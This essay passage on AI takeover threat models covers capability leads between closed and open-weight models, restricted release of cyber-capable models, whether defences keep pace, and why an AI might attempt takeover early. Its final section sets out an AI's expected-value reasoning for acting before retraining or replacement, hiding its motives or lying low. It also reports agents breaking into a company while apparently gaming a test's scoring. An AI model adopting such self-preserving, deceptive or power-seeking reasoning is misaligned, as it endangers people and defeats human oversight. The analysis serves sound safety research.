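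The last column uses a slower pace, taken from a Lyptus Research study of cyberattacks. The time horizon for cyberattack tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Lead | Ratio if capability doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.6 |
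| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 53 months | About 10,000 | About 630 |

Even at the faster pace, a leader would need to be about 53 months ahead to reach a ratio as large as Christiano's 10,000. In October 2026, that would mean everyone else still had the models of May 2022, half a year before the release of ChatGPT. The comparison with his figure for productivity is rough, but the measured leads are far shorter.

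There are reasons to think the true ratio is larger than two. A four-month lag means that closed models first reached the follower's present level four months earlier, and they may have improved quickly since. *How far behind is open-source AI* (2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months before, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Epoch AI reports that the average gap on its own index has been 8 points since January 2026, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At five points per doubling, the leader's time horizon would be about three times the follower's.

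Open-weight models may also look better in tests than they are in use. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for well-known benchmarks. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that the model could not have seen in training. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If a four-month lag is really eight months, the leader is four times as capable rather than twice.

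Companies also have models they haven't released. If a company tests a new model internally for three months, a rival that is four months behind the company's public model is seven months behind its internal one. This gap is very hard to measure from outside. The rival may have an unreleased model too, in which case the two delays partly cancel out.

A rival can make up for part of a lag by spending more on computing. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers let it process ten million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, instead of two million. At the study's own rate of progress, an improvement that large would take ten months, and open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind. A rival with an older model and a bigger budget could therefore outperform a leader short of computing power, if the older model benefited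 as much from the extra spending.

Test scores don't measure power, however, and a small difference in skill can matter a great deal or hardly at all. A reader of Grace's 2014 summary described a chess match in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older engine rated about 3050, lost 3.5 to 0.5 to the best engine of the day, rated 3290. With a rating gap of that size, the weaker side is expected to score 20 per cent. Naroditsky and his engine scored 12.5 per cent, so there is no sign that the human helped. If a struggle for power resembled chess, a modest lead might be enough to win. But an AI twice as good at finding software flaws would not have twice as many factories, and a rival with submarines could still retaliate.

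If capability grew faster, the same lead would give a larger advantage. For a four-month lead to give a 10,000-fold advantage in capability, capability would have to double about every nine days, some thirteen times as fast as assumed above. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, and a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. Both are much smaller than a thirteenfold acceleration, though neither came from AIs that could do most AI research themselves. Kokotajlo realised that a general acceleration may also shorten the leader's lead, because followers speed up as well.

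None of this rules out a decisive lead later, but anyone who predicts one should say which of these numbers will change and why.

### The same model in different hands

A company can shift the balance of power by changing who may use its model, even if the model stays the same. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview. That model and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest gains in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. In September, according to Axios, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

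The same AI can leave attackers with very different advantages, depending on who has it. Suppose a program has ten security flaws, some harder to find than others. An older AI can find the five easiest, and a newer one can find the nine easiest. If only the defenders have the newer AI, they can repair nine flaws, including all five that the attackers can find with the older one. If only the attackers have it, they can use four flaws that the defenders can't find. If both sides have it, the result depends on whether the defenders repair each flaw before the attackers use it.

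Restricted release is an attempt to bring about the first case. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Defenders appear to have used this time in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which it takes as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale. A disclosure protects users only after someone has fixed the flaw and they have installed the fix, so the number of disclosures overstates the improvement in security.

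The preparation time is also short. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind on cyber tasks, a capability that a company restricts in April could be available to anyone by October or November, and nobody can then withdraw it. Epoch's list includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. The restriction could end sooner if someone stole the model's weights.

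Safeguards show especially clearly that having a capability is different from being able to use it. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to measure their capabilities. With them off, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on a test of writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. The public versions of the American models have these safeguards on, while GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks, although it turned down most openly malicious requests. A criminal may therefore get more help from GLM-5.2, even though it is the weaker model.

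Price matters for the same reason. One attempt at an AISI network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the cheaper model for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help if success were partly luck, but much less if the cheaper model always got stuck at the same step. AISI could not tell whether models stopped because they lacked hacking skill or because they were poor at long tasks.

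Restricting access leaves more power with the company and whomever it selects. The staff of a single company might be what Grace calls a strategic unit, whereas many separate buyers would not be. A policy that protects hospitals from criminals could thus bring the company slightly closer to a decisive strategic advantage. This is a minor worry now because the lead is so short, but it would become serious if growth accelerated.

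Governments have only partial control over how far the leader stays ahead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models apparently did not cover open-source ones. A review of closed models can delay the leader, but it does not directly affect followers who publish their weights.

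### Whether defences keep up

AI takeover scenarios usually describe the attacker in more detail than the defences. In "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman systems within a few years. In the darker of its two endings, the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

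Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to *AI 2027* in July 2025, and Kokotajlo (2025) shared the reply on LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main complaint was that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He thought a world with such advanced technology would also have much better protection against disease, hacking and manipulation, and that none of the three would guarantee the AI victory.

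Defences against disease show how improvements can add up. Suppose, using invented figures, that each infected person would normally infect eight others, and that cleaner indoor air and rapid testing would each prevent two thirds of the infections that would otherwise occur. Either measure alone would reduce the eight to about 2.7, and the epidemic would still grow. Both together would reduce it to about 0.9, and the epidemic would die out. An AI designing a disease would look for one that spread by some route other than indoor air or that the tests could not detect, but its task would still be harder than in a world with neither measure.

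Proponents of the scenario can answer that an attacker may need only one gap. Filters in most buildings do not protect people in the others, and a disease may need only one successful release. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported an example from software. Firefox's developers had published security fixes that had not yet reached users, and GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, so the developers' work had helped the attacker. GLM-5.3 was an open-weight model six or seven months behind the frontier, so the attack did not require a lead.

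Buterin's reply included a graph showing that bugs per thousand lines of code have fallen since 1990. The trend is encouraging, but attackers care about the total number of bugs. If the rate falls to a tenth and programs become ten times as long, the total stays the same. Better tools for finding bugs help only if people can fix the bugs and distribute the fixes faster than attackers can exploit the bugs.

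Yet one gap is usually enough only to get in. In AISI's simulated network, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, and the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose there were defenders, who had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each step. The attacker would complete all 32 unnoticed with a probability of

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19,

or about one time in five. If the chance of noticing a step were only 1 per cent, the attacker would succeed unnoticed 73 per cent of the time. Small improvements in monitoring thus make a large difference to a long attack, and taking over the world would presumably require more steps than taking over a company's network. The attacker needs one gap at each stage, while the defenders may need to notice only one mistake. This favours the defenders when they have time to respond, and hardly helps them when the first step is to release a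 disease that nobody can recall.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the software company Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Defenders do have this advantage, because a repair is easy to copy. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thought the claim was overstated because attackers adapt faster. A hospital can't change its defences as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

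Delangue and Papadatos may both be right, since Delangue's argument is about what defenders could do and Papadatos's is about what they manage to do in time. Drexler's prepared world also depends on people deploying defences before they need them. The speed at which hospitals, governments and power companies install repairs may therefore matter as much as the attacking AI's intelligence. A writer who considers the advantage automatic would have no reason to study that speed or to spend money on improving it.

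Other AIs might do some of the defending. In a 2007 talk, which a reader of Grace's summary transcribed, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro said that humans would probably think too slowly to monitor AIs but that AIs could monitor each other. He hoped for a kind of constitution that every AI would have an interest in upholding, and said that work on the idea was only just beginning. The proposal fails if the AIs collude. It also fails if one AI runs most of the defences, since better filters would be of little use if the attacker maintained them. "AI 2027" is strongest on this point, because people have already given its AI control of much of the economy by the time it attacks.

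### Why an AI might act too early

Rivals also affect when an AI would try to take over. As Sotala pointed out, an AI with competitors may not be able to wait until it is strong enough for Bostrom's treacherous turn.

Suppose that an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success if it acts now. If it waits a year, its chance would rise to 60 per cent, but the probability that it will still be in a position to try is only 10 per cent. Its overall chance of success from waiting is

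0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06,

or 6 per cent. If success is all it cares about, it should act now, even though it expects to fail. More generally, acting now is better when the present chance of success exceeds the later chance multiplied by the probability of still being able to try. In this example, the AI should wait only if that probability is above one in six.

An AI could lose its opportunity in many ways. *Can the AI afford to wait* mentions that developers might change its goals through further training, or abandon it because a better model has appeared or the board has fired the chief executive. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning* adds that an AI of roughly human ability would know that others were developing more capable AIs, which would probably not share its goals. Leaders on Epoch's index have kept the top place for a median of seven weeks. Companies often keep a model in service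 after a rival overtakes it, so an AI may have longer than that to act, but stronger competitors are a realistic prospect.

*A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes such an AI during pre-release testing. It expects its developers to train a modified version of it with different goals, and suspects that a competitor has built a similar model or soon will. The post concludes that this AI would probably do best to attempt a takeover, even if the attempt was very unlikely to succeed. It might begin by urging its developers to stop training because the next model could kill them. That warning might be true, but it would leave out the AI's own reason for giving it.

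The post also points out an awkward consequence for people who want to slow AI down. Slower training runs would give each AI more time to plan before its successor arrived. In the example, this raises the probability that the AI will still be able to try later, so a hasty attempt becomes less likely and a well-prepared one more likely.

Much depends on what the AI expects from its successors. The calculation above assumes that being replaced is worth nothing to it. Let v be the value it places on being replaced, where a successful takeover is worth 1 and a failed one 0. Waiting is then worth

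0.06 + 0.9v,

which exceeds 0.10 if v is above about 0.044. An AI that expected its successors to achieve even 5 per cent of what it wanted would therefore do better to wait. The post reaches the same conclusion without the arithmetic. If later AIs are likely to create a world that has some value to this one and none to us, it has a reason to lie low and avoid alarming anyone.

An AI might also act early by mistake. *Will an Overconfident AGI Mistakenly Expect to Conquer the World* (2023) argues that an AI that wrongly believes it can take over the world will appear before one that can. The post compares this AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual resources. It would be very good at tasks it could practise and get feedback on, such as influencing public opinion, but worse at fighting a war, because its beliefs about wars would be hard to test. Competition makes such errors more dangerous,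 because if several AIs each have a 10 per cent chance of success and misjudge it differently, the first to attack will probably be the one that overestimates its chance the most.

Early attempts are even more likely if AIs have the indifference to risk that Bostrom described, and failed attempts could warn people. Suppose that one AI after another tries to take over, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. On average there are nine failures before the first success, but by the seventh attempt it is more likely than not that one has succeeded. The failures are useful only if people respond by becoming much harder to defeat, and there is still a 10 per cent chance that the first attempt succeeds and people get no warning.

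People might also fail to recognise a warning. The agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked a real company without permission, which could look like an early bid for power. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test they were taking was scored. If so, the incident is evidence that AIs can coordinate an attack, but not that these agents wanted power. A real takeover attempt might begin with a similar break-in, and its motive could be just as hard to establish.

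A lack of failed attempts would be ambiguous as well. It might mean that AIs have no wish to take over, that they are waiting for better odds, or that developers have stopped them without realising it. Someone who assumes that an AI waits until it is certain to win would expect no failures in any case, and so would learn nothing from their absence. On the relative reading, the absence of failures is modest evidence of safety, and stronger evidence if the AIs had rivals close behind them and little to hope for from their successors. Developers would learn from a failed attempt which defences had worked, though later AIs could learn the same by reading about it.
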